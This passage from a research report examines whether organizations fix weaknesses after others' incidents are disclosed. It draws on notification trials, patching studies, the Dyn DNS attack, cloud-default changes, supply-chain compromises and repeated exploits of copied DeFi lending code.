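Notifying organizations about a weakness can be redundant when they are already under pressure to fix it. In 2018, web browsers were about to stop trusting certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, from the company Symantec. Visitors to any site that still used one would soon see a full-page warning. Zeng and colleagues notified 665 affected sites and left another 50 without a notice for comparison. By the end, only about 12% of sites in either group still had the old certificates, and the notices had made no detectable difference. With such a small comparison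 group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, but the notices could not have added much when almost all the sites were already acting.

Owners also respond more when the harm has already begun. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 62% of notified owners cleaned up their malware-infected websites, against 45% of owners who had not been notified. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a more forceful approach, quarantining a vulnerable system until its owner fixed it. A postmortem can show the damage an incident caused, but it cannot force readers to act, and they may still expect to escape such damage themselves.

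### Naming organizations in public

Two experiments directly tested the effect of publicity on outgoing spam. An organization that sends a lot of spam often has computers that criminals control, so outsiders can use the amount of spam as a rough measure of poor security.

In a 2013 study of 1,718 networks in eight countries, Qian Tang and colleagues regularly published rankings of the worst sources of spam in some of the countries but not in the others. Networks in the countries with published rankings reduced their outgoing spam by about 16% relative to the rest. Because the rankings covered whole countries, some other national change could have contributed. The study also found that the more spam the worst offender sent, the less likely other organizations were to reduce their own, perhaps because they felt they looked good by comparison. A postmortem of an unusually careless company could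 reassure its readers in the same way, much as staff at the chemical plant dismissed the fire at their sister site.

In 2016, Shu He and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on nearly 8,000 US organizations. They prepared reports comparing each organization's outgoing spam with its industry peers', then shared them either privately or publicly. Public reports significantly reduced spam among organizations that had been sending a lot of it. The researchers also found that organizations responded to what happened to others in their industry.

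That peer effect is closer to this report's subject than anything in the notification trials, because organizations were reacting to information about somebody else. But the published information was a score that didn't explain how any organization had gone wrong, so organizations could respond to protect their reputations without learning anything about security. By contrast, a postmortem explains a failure in some detail, but it puts at risk only the reputation of the organization that has already failed.

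### Facts and stories

Postmortems usually tell a story, while vulnerability notices give facts and instructions. Rick Wash and Molly Cooper compared the two formats in a 2018 experiment on training people to resist phishing, the deceptive emails criminals send to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Some people received the training as facts and advice, and others received the same lessons as a short story. The researchers then tested whether they clicked on a simulated phishing email. The experiment also varied whether the training appeared to come from a security expert or from someone like the recipient.

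Facts and advice reduced clicking, but only when they appeared to come from the expert. Stories were somewhat less effective overall and worked much better when they appeared to come from a peer. Applied to incident reports, this would favor a narrative from the engineers who lived through an incident and a plain list of instructions from a security agency. That is a large extrapolation, however, because Wash and Cooper measured whether individuals avoided a link, which takes a moment and needs nobody's approval, whereas a company that learns from a postmortem may have to rebuild part of a system.

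### From a private warning to a public postmortem

In the notification trials, researchers had already established that the flaw applied to the recipient and found it in the recipient's system. Readers of a public postmortem have to do both of these difficult steps themselves, and the Heartbleed survey suggests that even informed readers who look for a flaw will miss some instances of it. This is one argument for notifying peers directly after AI agent incidents. Direct notification works only if an outsider can tell who is affected, which is harder when the weakness is a design pattern.

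In other respects, the trials may underestimate what a postmortem can do. Many recipients never opened the message, and some who did suspected a scam. Neither problem arises when an engineer seeks out Cloudflare's account of an outage. In the second Stock trial, at least 72% of owners who opened the detailed report about an exposed repository fixed it. However, people who open such reports are probably more conscientious than those who don't, and only about 36% of WordPress owners who opened theirs fixed the problem.

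None of these trials randomized access to a postmortem, and the notification trials counted only repairs that a scan could detect from outside.

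## Patching after vulnerabilities are made public

Readers of a notice that comes with a patch have less to do than readers of any other incident report, so if published reports change other organizations' systems at all, the effect should be easiest to see in patching. But the vendor (the company or project that maintains the product) has to write the patch, and users then have to install it. Publicity may make the vendor act faster and still leave most users exposed.

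### Pressure on vendors

Vendors have more reason to fix a flaw quickly once customers and attackers know about it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) measured this effect using records from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because they had better contacts at CERT/CC or valued its analysis.

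A simple comparison of public and private flaws can give the opposite result. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the 2001 to 2003 data behind the journal version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), and found that vendors took longer to patch public flaws. The post attributes this to finders, who tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and to vendors, who fix dangerous flaws first.

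The post concludes that, after adjusting for severity and other differences, patches took about 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. That conclusion is doubtful because the average coefficient for private disclosure is positive, which in this kind of model normally means that patches are released sooner. The effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003. The reanalysis illustrates how severity can distort the comparison, but it neither confirms nor refutes the 29-day figure.

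That estimate is also old. Coordinated disclosure is now common, so a vendor can feel the pressure of a deadline before anything is public.

### Eighteen years of web servers

*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked whether more than 150,000 medium and large US organizations updated Apache, a free program that sends web pages to visitors, between 2000 and 2018. Apache servers usually include their version number in their responses, and the Internet Archive, which saves copies of websites, records it. The study compared 4.9 million of these monthly records with the dates on which Apache's maintainers disclosed and fixed each of 28 severe flaws. A longer draft, *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024), describes the method.

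On average, 57% of the organizations were running a version with a severe flaw that a newer, free version had already fixed. Nearly 76% put off at least one such update for six months or more. The maintainers rarely caused the delay, because from 2006 onward they almost always had a fix ready by the time they disclosed a flaw.

Users were slow to install three updates that the maintainers released in July 2006 to fix a flaw attackers could use to knock a server offline. Just after the release, 92% of the organizations were running vulnerable versions. That share fell by about 1.7 percentage points a month and was still above 30% three years later. Many owners patched much faster after Heartbleed, but that flaw received worldwide news coverage.

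These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. An old version is not always open to attack, because some flaws matter only in certain configurations. Some suppliers of Linux, the operating system that many servers run, also add security fixes to an old version of Apache without changing its number, so a method that relies on version numbers can count a patched server as unpatched. The sample also leaves out organizations that hide their exact version, and these may or may not be more careful than the rest.

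### The cost of updating

Murciano-Goroff and colleagues then asked which updates organizations installed fastest. They compared each organization with itself across different releases, because comparing organizations with each other would be misleading. An organization that never updates has an old version with many flaws, so each new release fixes a lot of them at once, and it would look as if fixing more flaws made organizations slower to update. The researchers treat the results as causal because a typical Apache user has no influence over when someone finds a flaw in the software or what else goes into the update.

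| Difference between updates | Change in the rate at which organizations install |
|---|---|
| One more severe flaw fixed | 8% to 19% higher |
| Fixes a severe flaw with the top score for ease of attack | 26% to 32% higher |
| One more minor flaw fixed | 6% to 9% lower |
| 10% more changes to features | 0.7% to 0.9% lower |
| Belongs to the same major version as the user's current one | 216% to 227% higher |

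The last row shows by far the largest effect. A major version, such as the move from Apache 1.3 to 2.0, brings large changes that can break a website, while an update within a major version changes much less. Suppose 10% of organizations would install a fix in a given month if it required a new major version. Listing one additional severe flaw in the notice would raise that to between 11% and 12%. Offering the same fix as a small update would raise it to about 32%.

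Severity therefore has some effect. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues wrote in a December 2023 draft that disclosing severe fixes "does not jolt firms into installing them", but later softened this to say that it does not jolt all firms. Neither version compares disclosure with silence, because the maintainers announced every one of these fixes. The study can show only that firms install fixes a little faster when the announcement is more alarming and much faster when the update is easier.

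The researchers also suggest that vendors stop announcing fixes for minor flaws, because the announcements put users off. But a release that fixes more minor flaws is also bigger, and the data do not show whether users are avoiding it because of the announcement or because of the testing it requires. If the reason is testing, a shorter announcement would not help. Issuing severe fixes as separate small updates, which the researchers also recommend, would make more sense.

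Comparisons between organizations are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that the burden of updating discourages patching. Organizations that hosted their website with a large cloud provider were 11 to 20 percentage points less likely to be running a version with a severe, already fixed flaw. Those new to Apache, with no older setup to preserve, were 3 to 5 points less likely. Busy websites were 3 to 5 points more likely to be running such a version, even though they had the most to lose from an attack. This may be because a faulty update would also do them more harm. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between organizations that their size, industry and website did not explain.

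More recent data from inside companies suggest that slow repair is still common. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) analyzed 1.6 million applications that companies had scanned with a service from the security firm Veracode. Companies took 358 days to fix half of the flaws in outside components, compared with 243 days for flaws of all kinds. The median organization fixed about 10% of its backlog each month. These companies already had a list of their flaws, so lack of information is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

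*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies based on interviews, surveys and other data from people who manage software vulnerabilities. The most persistent obstacles were too little time and security expertise, poorly coordinated processes, tools that were hard to fit into existing work, and uncertainty about who was responsible for a vulnerability. A clearer notice could help with the shortage of expertise, but companies would still have to work out which team is responsible for a forgotten server.

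### Breaches at similar organizations

Murciano-Goroff and colleagues also tested a question close to this report's main one, which was whether organizations ran safer versions of Apache when others in their state or industry had disclosed more data breaches, or when those breaches had exposed more people's records. They used 2,366 breaches disclosed between 2005 and 2018. The association was negligible, and its direction varied between models.

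This result is discouraging, but the test was crude. Many of the breaches probably had nothing to do with web servers, and a hospital that hears about a laptop stolen from another hospital has no reason to update Apache. It might encrypt its own laptops instead, which the study would not have detected. Breach disclosures also often tell customers which data were lost without explaining how. The result is evidence against the idea that news of a nearby breach makes organizations more careful in general, but it doesn't show whether a detailed account of a breach would lead them to fix the weakness behind it.

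### Installing a patch without learning from it

An organization can install a patch and be no better prepared for the next flaw. In the Apache data, each extra month an organization had taken to patch its previous severe flaw was associated with at least a 1.8% lower rate of installing the current patch. This association nearly disappeared when the researchers compared each organization only with itself, so it mostly reflects stable habits. If long delays had usually prompted organizations to change their routines, they should have installed the next patch faster.

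Vendors can also fix one flaw and leave related ones unfixed, as React's team did with its first patch. Few users could have found the two remaining flaws, because doing so required reading React's code and knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

That search is mainly the job of the vendor and anyone who has written similar software. Projects that copied the code, as many blockchain projects do, also need to search, because a copy does not receive the original's updates. The description of the mistake is the most useful part of a notice for them, but React's team withheld it at first for safety.

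### Deadlines for flaws under attack

Since November 2021, the US agency CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a set date. Private firms have no such deadline but may use the catalog to decide which flaws to fix first.

If agencies repair listed flaws faster than firms do, the deadline may be one reason, but agencies may also differ in what they run and how closely they are supervised. The Apache study provides a rough baseline from before the catalog existed. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management*, a summary of the study, reports that government organizations were only about half a percentage point less likely than others to be running a version with a severe, already fixed flaw. A large gap today would therefore be hard to attribute to government bodies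 always having been more diligent. The comparison is inexact because the baseline is not limited to the federal agencies that now face deadlines.

Another difficulty is that a listing often comes long after the first public notice. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, combined the KEV catalog with similar catalogs from other organizations and with reported sightings of attacks. When evidence of exploitation appeared after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days, and most of that evidence was catalog listings. Organizations that patch promptly would have finished by then, so a listing mainly reaches those that are slow or do not know they have the flaw. Measuring from the day of listing shows how this remaining group responds to a reminder, while measuring from disclosure also includes months in which no deadline applied.

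### Attackers read the notices too

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and releasing a patch lets them compare the old code with the new. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research showing that both events increase attacks in the short run and that disclosure brings attacks forward. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) studied records from 11 million computers. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, the study identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and attacks rose up to 100,000-fold once the flaws were public.

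Those 18 flaws were unusual because attackers already had working ways to exploit them. The figure is also a count of attacks, many of which may have hit computers that were already patched. Still, an organization that takes six months to install an update is exposed to many more attackers during that time than it was before the notice.

Delaying disclosure of a vulnerability in an open-source project can leave ordinary users uninformed while a determined attacker already has the fix to study. *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) examined Linux, whose developers normally discuss every change in public but handle serious security fixes privately. Those fixes stand out when they appear in the public code without earlier discussion. Over seven months, the researchers identified fixes for 12 vulnerabilities this way, between 2 and 179 days before the official disclosure.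 They did not show that attackers had done the same.

### Project Glasswing

If every notice helps attackers, a sudden increase in notices should lead to more attacks. Mosk tested this after Anthropic, an AI company, announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The project gave selected US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, so they could defend their own software and open-source software. Mosk followed 13 of these organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, which had each been publishing an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month.

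Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with two other groups. The first was 267 Chinese firms, none of which could have joined the project because Anthropic's rules had barred them from all its models since September 2025. But these firms are much smaller and disclose under different national rules. The second was 26 large firms outside China, which are more similar to the Glasswing firms. Some of these may have gained access when the project expanded in June, so Mosk ended that comparison in May.

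The estimated increase depends heavily on which firms are used for comparison. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled through September, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, they rose by about 40% through May, with weaker statistical evidence. Part of the difference may come from the first comparison's later end date, since the increase was largest from June onward.

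Attacks did not increase correspondingly. The share of Glasswing vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within three months of publication started at 1.9% and fell by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The share exploited within one month started at 1.4% and fell by a similar proportion relative to the Chinese firms, but the fall in the three-month share was not statistically significant in that comparison. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because only 13 firms had access.

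The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If a firm publishes 100 flaws and then 200, and attackers use the same two each time, the share halves but customers are no safer from those two. Mosk found roughly this pattern. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change measurably relative to the large non-Chinese firms, even though the number with publicly available attack code rose by about two-thirds. The data rule out a doubling of exploited vulnerabilities but not a moderate rise or fall.

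The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for exploitation, so the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms is more informative here. Only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities in the main study period were exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on the Chinese firms' products also appears a median of 175 days after publication, while evidence of attacks on Glasswing products typically appears on the day of publication.

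One explanation is that attackers have limited time and pick the most profitable flaws, so they ignore most extra notices. If so, vendors can worry less about publishing fixes for flaws they found themselves. This applies less to a company writing up a real attack, because its report describes a method someone has already found worth using. Three months is also a short time to look for attacks when many users take far longer to patch.

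Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed vendors' repairs. Linux distributions also kept up, releasing their own fixes a median of one day after publication. He did not observe whether anyone installed the fixes. Users will probably have more updates to install as more flaws are made public, since Anthropic reported that its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them.

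### Missing dates

Public records often don't show whether users had a patch before attackers struck. In November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected every vulnerability with evidence of exploitation in a large database that draws on CVE records, vendors' notices, several catalogs of exploited flaws and reports of attacks. Of the 3,756 with a dated sign of exploitation, only 590 (15.7%) also had a dated patch.

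Many of the vulnerabilities without a patch date did have a patch. At least 821 of them had a link marked as leading to a patch, but the standard CVE format has no field for the date of a fix. Microsoft and Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, supplied 532 of the 590 dates that do exist. For a component that Red Hat packages, the date is often when Red Hat shipped the fix, which can be months after the original project released it.

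The exploitation dates are even less reliable. About 2,400 of them are the dates when a catalog listed the flaw, not when someone first saw an attack. CISA listed 287 vulnerabilities on its catalog's first day, and attackers had been using some of them for years. The researchers set aside 135 of the 590 pairs because the exploitation date fell on a day when a catalog had listed or imported a large batch. In another 89, both events fell on the same day, so their order is unknown.

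Of the remaining 366 cases, the recorded patch came before the recorded exploitation in 307 and after it in 59. In those 59, the median delay was 7.6 days. This figure mostly measures the time between a catalog entry and the release of a repackaged patch, so the time users spent under attack without a fix could be longer or shorter.

In the researchers' first attempt, one data-collection program labeled the publication of attack code as an attack, so 40% of the exploitation dates were actually publication dates. Correcting this cut the median gap from 39.5 days to 10.6. The researchers could find the mistake only because their system kept the source of every date.

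The records contain even less information about how vendors and users responded. None of the exploited vulnerabilities had a date for when someone told the vendor or when the vendor acknowledged the report, so nobody could use this data to repeat Arora and colleagues' test of whether publicity makes vendors respond faster. Vendors could publish those dates, and catalogs could record the date of the first observed attack separately from the date of listing. The dates when users installed the patch would still be missing, because only the users' own organizations have them.

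## Changes at other firms after outages and breaches

When an incident comes with no patch, other firms have to pay to redesign part of their own systems. Researchers can measure this response only where the redesign is visible from outside. The best example is the response to an October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system for other firms.

### What the attack on Dyn exposed

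The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. When someone types www.example.com, a program called a resolver asks a root server where to find the servers for ".com". It asks those servers which nameservers hold the records for example.com, then asks one of them for the address. Resolvers store the answers, usually for a day at most, so a site can stay reachable during a brief failure of its nameservers. If the nameservers are still down when the stored answers expire, most visitors can't reach the site even if its own computers are working.

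On October 21, 2016, attackers used a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices to flood Dyn's nameservers with traffic. For several hours, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix, CNBC and other sites that relied on Dyn.

If a website lists nameservers from two companies, resolvers can use one if the other fails. Sumo Logic, a data analysis firm that already had a second provider, stayed reachable during the attack, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes. Internet engineering guidance from 1997 had already explained why sites need backup nameservers.

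*Evidence of Decreasing Internet Entropy* (Bates, Bowers and colleagues, 2018) describes adding a second DNS provider as "comparatively costless", but the two providers' records have to match, and the *Guardian* wrote its own software to keep them synchronized. Cloudflare's DNS customers could not add a second provider because of the company's security design.

### Dyn's customers and everyone else

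Each month, Bates and colleagues checked which companies provided nameservers for the 1,000 most visited US sites ending in .com, .net or .org. For five years before the attack, between 91% and 93% of the sites relied on a single provider. The share fell from 92.2% at the start of October 2016 to 89.4% a month later, and to 87.3% by May 2017. Because the share had been stable for so long, the attack is by far the most likely cause of the drop.

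Most of the change came from sites that the attack had hit. Bates and colleagues found that 52 sites that stayed in the sample added a provider between October and May, and more than half of them had relied only on Dyn. At the time of the attack, 84 sites in the sample relied only on Dyn.

| Sites with a single provider in October 2016 | Number | Added another by May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on Dyn | 84 | At least 27 (32%) |
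| Relied on another company or on themselves | About 800 | At most 25 (3%) |

Even the 3% is a generous estimate of what peers learned, since a few of those sites would have added a provider anyway.

Among the sites still using Dyn, the share with no other provider fell to 48% soon after the attack and 36% by May. Those figures leave out customers who dropped Dyn altogether. Digitopoly's *The Aftermath of the Dyn DDOS Attack*, a column by one of the researchers, reports that Dyn lost a quarter of its customers within a couple of months. The share of Amazon's DNS customers with a second provider also rose, from no more than 4% to about 13%. Many of the sites with a second provider had been using Dyn and added Amazon as a backup, so the rise doesn't necessarily show that Amazon's existing customers learned from the attack.

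Use of backup DNS providers did not spread later either. *Internet Entropy* (Bowers and Zittrain, 2021), by two members of the team, reports data up to July 2018 showing that adoption levelled off within months of the attack. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) compares the 100,000 most popular sites in December 2016 with the same sites in 2020. About 0.5% had gained a backup provider and 0.5% had given one up. Another 10.7% had moved from running their own DNS to relying on a single outside company, while 6% had gone the other way. The share of sites that would go offline if one outside provider failed therefore rose by 4.7 percentage points, although it fell by two points among the top 100.

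Kashaf and colleagues took their first measurement two months after the attack, so they missed the initial reaction that Bates and colleagues recorded. The Kashaf study shows only that other sites did not catch up over the next three years.

Most smaller sites that suffered the outage did not add or change providers in the weeks that followed. In *No Time for Downtime*, Haq, claffy and colleagues (2022) followed some 106,000 domain names that had used Dyn the day before the attack. Within 20 days, the owners of 1,361 had added another provider and the owners of 1,836 had stopped using Dyn, at least for a time. Together these make up 3% of the total, and any that moved from Dyn to another single provider still depended on one company. The rate was much higher among popular sites, at 14.3% of Dyn customers in the world's top million sites and 42.9% of the few in the top 100. The researchers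 stopped at 20 days because news that Oracle was buying Dyn could have caused later departures, so the study may miss sites that took longer to redesign their systems.

Many of these owners may have had good reason not to act. Large DNS companies are nearly always available, and a small site may lose less in a few hours offline than it would spend on a second provider. Some sites also stayed reachable through stored DNS answers. Other owners may have responded in ways outsiders could not see, such as asking their DNS company how it would handle a similar attack. Some could not easily tell that they were exposed. Pinterest, for example, went down because it used Fastly, a web content delivery company that used Dyn.

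Still, the conditions for learning were unusually good. The attack made headlines, commentators urged sites to add a provider, the remedy was well known and fairly cheap, and a site owner could check for the weakness in minutes. The measured response includes the effect of that publicity, so a technical report alone would probably have achieved less.

### Capital One and Amazon's metadata service

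In July 2019 the US bank Capital One announced that an intruder had copied data on about 106 million people from its systems on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Each machine a customer rents on AWS can query a "metadata service" for information about itself, including temporary credentials that give access to other parts of the customer's account. Outsiders cannot reach the service's internal address, but some applications fetch web pages for users, and an attacker can make a badly written one fetch and return the credentials. *State of AWS Security* (2022), by the cloud monitoring company Datadog, lists Capital One among several high-profile victims of this technique.

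Amazon released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, in November 2019. It requires a program to obtain a session token and include it in every later request. An attacker who tricks an application into sending requests can usually make it send only simple ones, which are not enough to get the token. Amazon initially left the old version on, so customers had to switch it off to get the full protection.

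Datadog has measured how many of its customers' machines enforce the new version, IMDSv2. *From detection to enforcement* gives the 2023 figure, *State of Cloud Security* (2024) gives the 2024 figure, and *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the 2025 figure. The dates of the default changes come mainly from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023).

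| Date | Machines enforcing IMDSv2 | New defaults since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 7% | None |
| 2023 | 21% | On for Amazon's new version of Linux (March 2023) |
| September 2024 | 32% | On for the console's quick-start launches (November 2023); planned for new machine types (mid-2024) |
| 2025 | About 50% | None listed |

In March 2024, AWS also gave customers a single setting that turns on enforcement for all new machines in an account within a region (AWS, 2024).

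By September 2022, after three years of publicity about the breach and almost three years with a free remedy available, only 7% of machines enforced the remedy. Adoption rose sharply after Amazon started changing the defaults. In 2024, customers enforced the remedy on 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks, but on only 10% of those more than a year old. If growing awareness of the breach had been the main cause of the rise, customers would probably have changed more of their old machines too, since Amazon lets them do this without a restart.

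Part of the delay is due to fear of breaking something, because an old application may still need the first version. But 70% of machines had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, while 32% enforced it. Owners could probably have switched off the first version on more than a third of all machines without causing problems.

This evidence cannot fully separate the effect of defaults from the effect of awareness, and Datadog credits both. Its customers may not be typical, and the sample grew from about 600 organizations in 2022 to thousands in later years. Teams that launch new machines may also be more up to date. Microsoft's and Google's clouds had comparable protection on by default, which suggests a provider could have closed this gap without waiting for customers to study a breach.

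The breach may still have had a large effect through its influence on Amazon. US Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the company asking whether attackers had used this technique against Capital One, and the new version appeared within four months of the bank's announcement. Amazon's own timeline doesn't mention the breach, so the connection is likely but unproven. If it is real, one customer's breach led Amazon to release the new version and, years later, to change the defaults for other customers.

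Safer default settings also have limits. In April 2023, after years of leaks from storage areas that customers had exposed by mistake, Amazon began blocking public access to new storage areas, called buckets. The change did not apply to older buckets. By September 2024, 79% of buckets had the block, up from 73% in Datadog's report a year earlier, but anyone could still read about 1.5% of buckets. By 2025, adoption had started to level off. Microsoft made a similar change in November 2023, and the share of storage containers on its cloud that were public fell from 5% in Datadog's 2023 report to 2.6% in its 2024 report.

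### Three outages from changes sent everywhere at once

Three cloud and security companies published detailed accounts of large outages between July 2024 and November 2025. Each account describes a data file or record that reached machines everywhere before anyone noticed that it crashed the software.

| Outage | What the company sent out | How it spread | Why the software failed |
|---|---|---|---|
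| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | Rules for detecting attacks | To customers' Windows computers worldwide in one release | A rule used a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20 |
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | A usage-limit policy with blank fields | To every region within seconds | Recently added code could not handle the blanks |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | A file for recognizing automated visitors, at twice its normal size | Across the network within minutes | The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the code had no safe way to handle that |

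These outages had different immediate causes. Google's code did not contain CrowdStrike's coding error, and engineers at neither company would have predicted why Cloudflare's file doubled in size. All the companies could release new code gradually, but they sent this data everywhere at once. The same gap contributed to Cloudflare's December outage.

Cloudflare's outage began with a change to database permissions that the company was introducing gradually. The database produced a faulty file whenever an updated part of it handled the request for it, and another system sent that file to the whole network. A peer that checked only whether its engineers made changes in stages could have missed this risk. It would be more useful to check whether any automatic process can send its output everywhere without a health check along the way.

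In 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release its detection rules in stages. Google went further in its outage report, concluding that even data needed worldwide should be distributed gradually, with time to catch problems. Cloudflare had reason to read that report, because the outage had disrupted Cloudflare services that relied partly on Google for storage. Its published response concentrated on ending that reliance, much as other sites had added a backup for Dyn. Five months later, Cloudflare had its own outage of the same general type, and it had another in December.

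Some companies may have learned from these reports, but outsiders can't inspect a company's release process, so no one knows how many changed theirs. If 50 companies had the same gap and 40 closed it after reading about CrowdStrike, the public would see outages only at the other ten. Still, the sequence shows that a prominent, detailed report was not enough to remove the pattern from two of the most technically capable companies in the industry.

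Customers of these companies also have a harder task than Dyn's customers did. According to *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026), there is no standard way to spread a website across two content delivery networks, which store copies of a site close to its visitors. Two such networks may also depend on the same large cloud company for storage or logins, so using both may give less protection than it appears to.

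### Compromised software components

In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub Actions, which automatically tests and releases software. The attacker pointed the add-on's existing version labels to malicious code that copied passwords and keys into project logs. Projects that had already pinned the add-on to the fingerprint of a safe copy, instead of a version label, kept running the safe code. In September and again in November 2025, self-spreading malware called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript components, and stole credentials from developers who installed them.

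Other firms could respond by pinning add-ons, waiting a few days before installing new releases, or replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) offers some evidence on the last two. Among organizations that use GitHub Actions with Amazon's cloud, the share relying only on short-lived credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share rose by almost the same amount each year, so the figures show no jump after any one attack. Without figures from before 2024, we also can't tell whether the attacks sped up an existing trend. The 2026 shares for Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure were much lower, at 22% and 5%.

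The evidence on waiting before installing new releases looks worse. Datadog found that 60% of organizations were running at least one component less than a day old in September 2026, even though the community usually finds and contains hijacked packages within hours. The median organization's cloud applications use 362 components, and one quick update is enough to put it in this group. Only 21% of applications contained components that new. Datadog gives no earlier figure for comparison.

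Some of those quick updates may also have been sensible. A company that installed React's patch on the day of its release was running a day-old component too, but waiting would have made it less safe. Because hijacked packages are a reason to delay new releases and vulnerability notices are a reason to install them at once, a firm that reads both kinds of report needs a rule that delays all new releases except urgent security fixes.

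A company that runs a shared platform can make a security change for all its users instead of relying on each one to work out what to do. In December 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, disabled an older type of long-lived publishing token for all developers. Like Amazon's defaults, the change applied even to people who had never read about the attacks.

### Security spending after a breach

Company records allow a broader test of whether firms change after an attack, though they contain little about specific weaknesses. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examines 102 US organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. The researchers matched each one with a similar-sized organization in the same industry that had not reported an attack, then used a commercial database to compare both groups' security products in 2018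 and 2022.

The victims and the other firms started out almost identical. By 2022 the victims had gone from 1.87 to 4.31 of the database's 12 categories of security product, and the other firms from 2.01 to 3.59, so the victims gained about 0.86 categories more. In the four categories the researchers consider most important, which include firewalls and tools that control who can log in, only the victims gained. They rose from 1.31 to 1.91, while the other firms slipped from 1.41 to 1.37.

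Hajizada and colleagues also conclude that victims moved toward large vendors and vendors that sell several kinds of product, but this result is fragile. On average, victims added 6.55 products from the multi-product vendors and the other firms added 6.21. This small gap becomes large only because the analysis uses the logarithm of each count plus 0.01. On that scale, going from no products to one counts nearly seven times as much as going from one to two, so firms that started with none dominate the result.

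The finding on categories is more convincing, though owning a product doesn't mean using it well. Insurers or regulators may have required some of the purchases, and some of the comparison firms may have suffered attacks that they never disclosed. The comparison firms may also have bought some of their new products because of attacks on others in their industry. The study can't measure how much they learned from the victims, because every firm could read about ransomware and there is no uninformed group to compare them with.

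Musaib Ashraf's *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (2022) found that firms whose peers had suffered a data breach tended to improve their internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records and systems reliable. That seems to conflict with the Apache study, in which breaches at similar organizations had no clear effect on whether firms ran safe web servers. Both findings can be true if news of a breach prompts directors and auditors to ask for better controls but doesn't lead anyone to check a particular server.

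Firms may also copy their peers' security purchases without learning from those peers' failures. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of information security managers in Finland who followed others when choosing security products. Such a manager may be better protected after a wave of attacks, but only against the threats the other firms bought the product to stop.

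## Repeated exploits of copied code in decentralized finance

Outsiders can see far more of how peers respond in decentralized finance, or DeFi, than in cloud computing. In DeFi, programs on a blockchain lend and trade cryptocurrency without a bank. Anyone can read most of the code and trace the funds, and security firms often explain a theft within hours. Many DeFi projects are forks, which began as copies of another project's code. Two forks of the same program are about as alike as two organizations' systems can be, and each can lose everything its users have deposited, so if write-ups lead peers to fix weaknesses, the effect should appear in DeFi.

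DeFi is an unusual industry because many projects are small, some have no maintainers, and a thief can turn a flaw into money immediately. A poor record in DeFi would therefore be weaker evidence about banks or hospitals than about other small software projects.

### How an empty market loses money

The longest series of repeated thefts involves Compound V2, a lending program with more than 100 forks, according to BlockSec's *Hundred Finance Incident* (2024). The program runs a separate market for each coin. A user who deposits a coin receives shares in that market, which can serve as collateral for borrowing other coins. The program values each share at the exchange rate:

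exchange rate = (coins held + coins lent out − reserves) ÷ number of shares

The program uses the balance of the market's account as "coins held". Anyone can send coins to that account without making a deposit. Such a donation creates no new shares, so each existing share becomes more valuable. In a busy market, the gain goes to other shareholders and is spread thinly. If a million shares are worth one coin each, a donation of 998 coins raises their value by about 0.1%.

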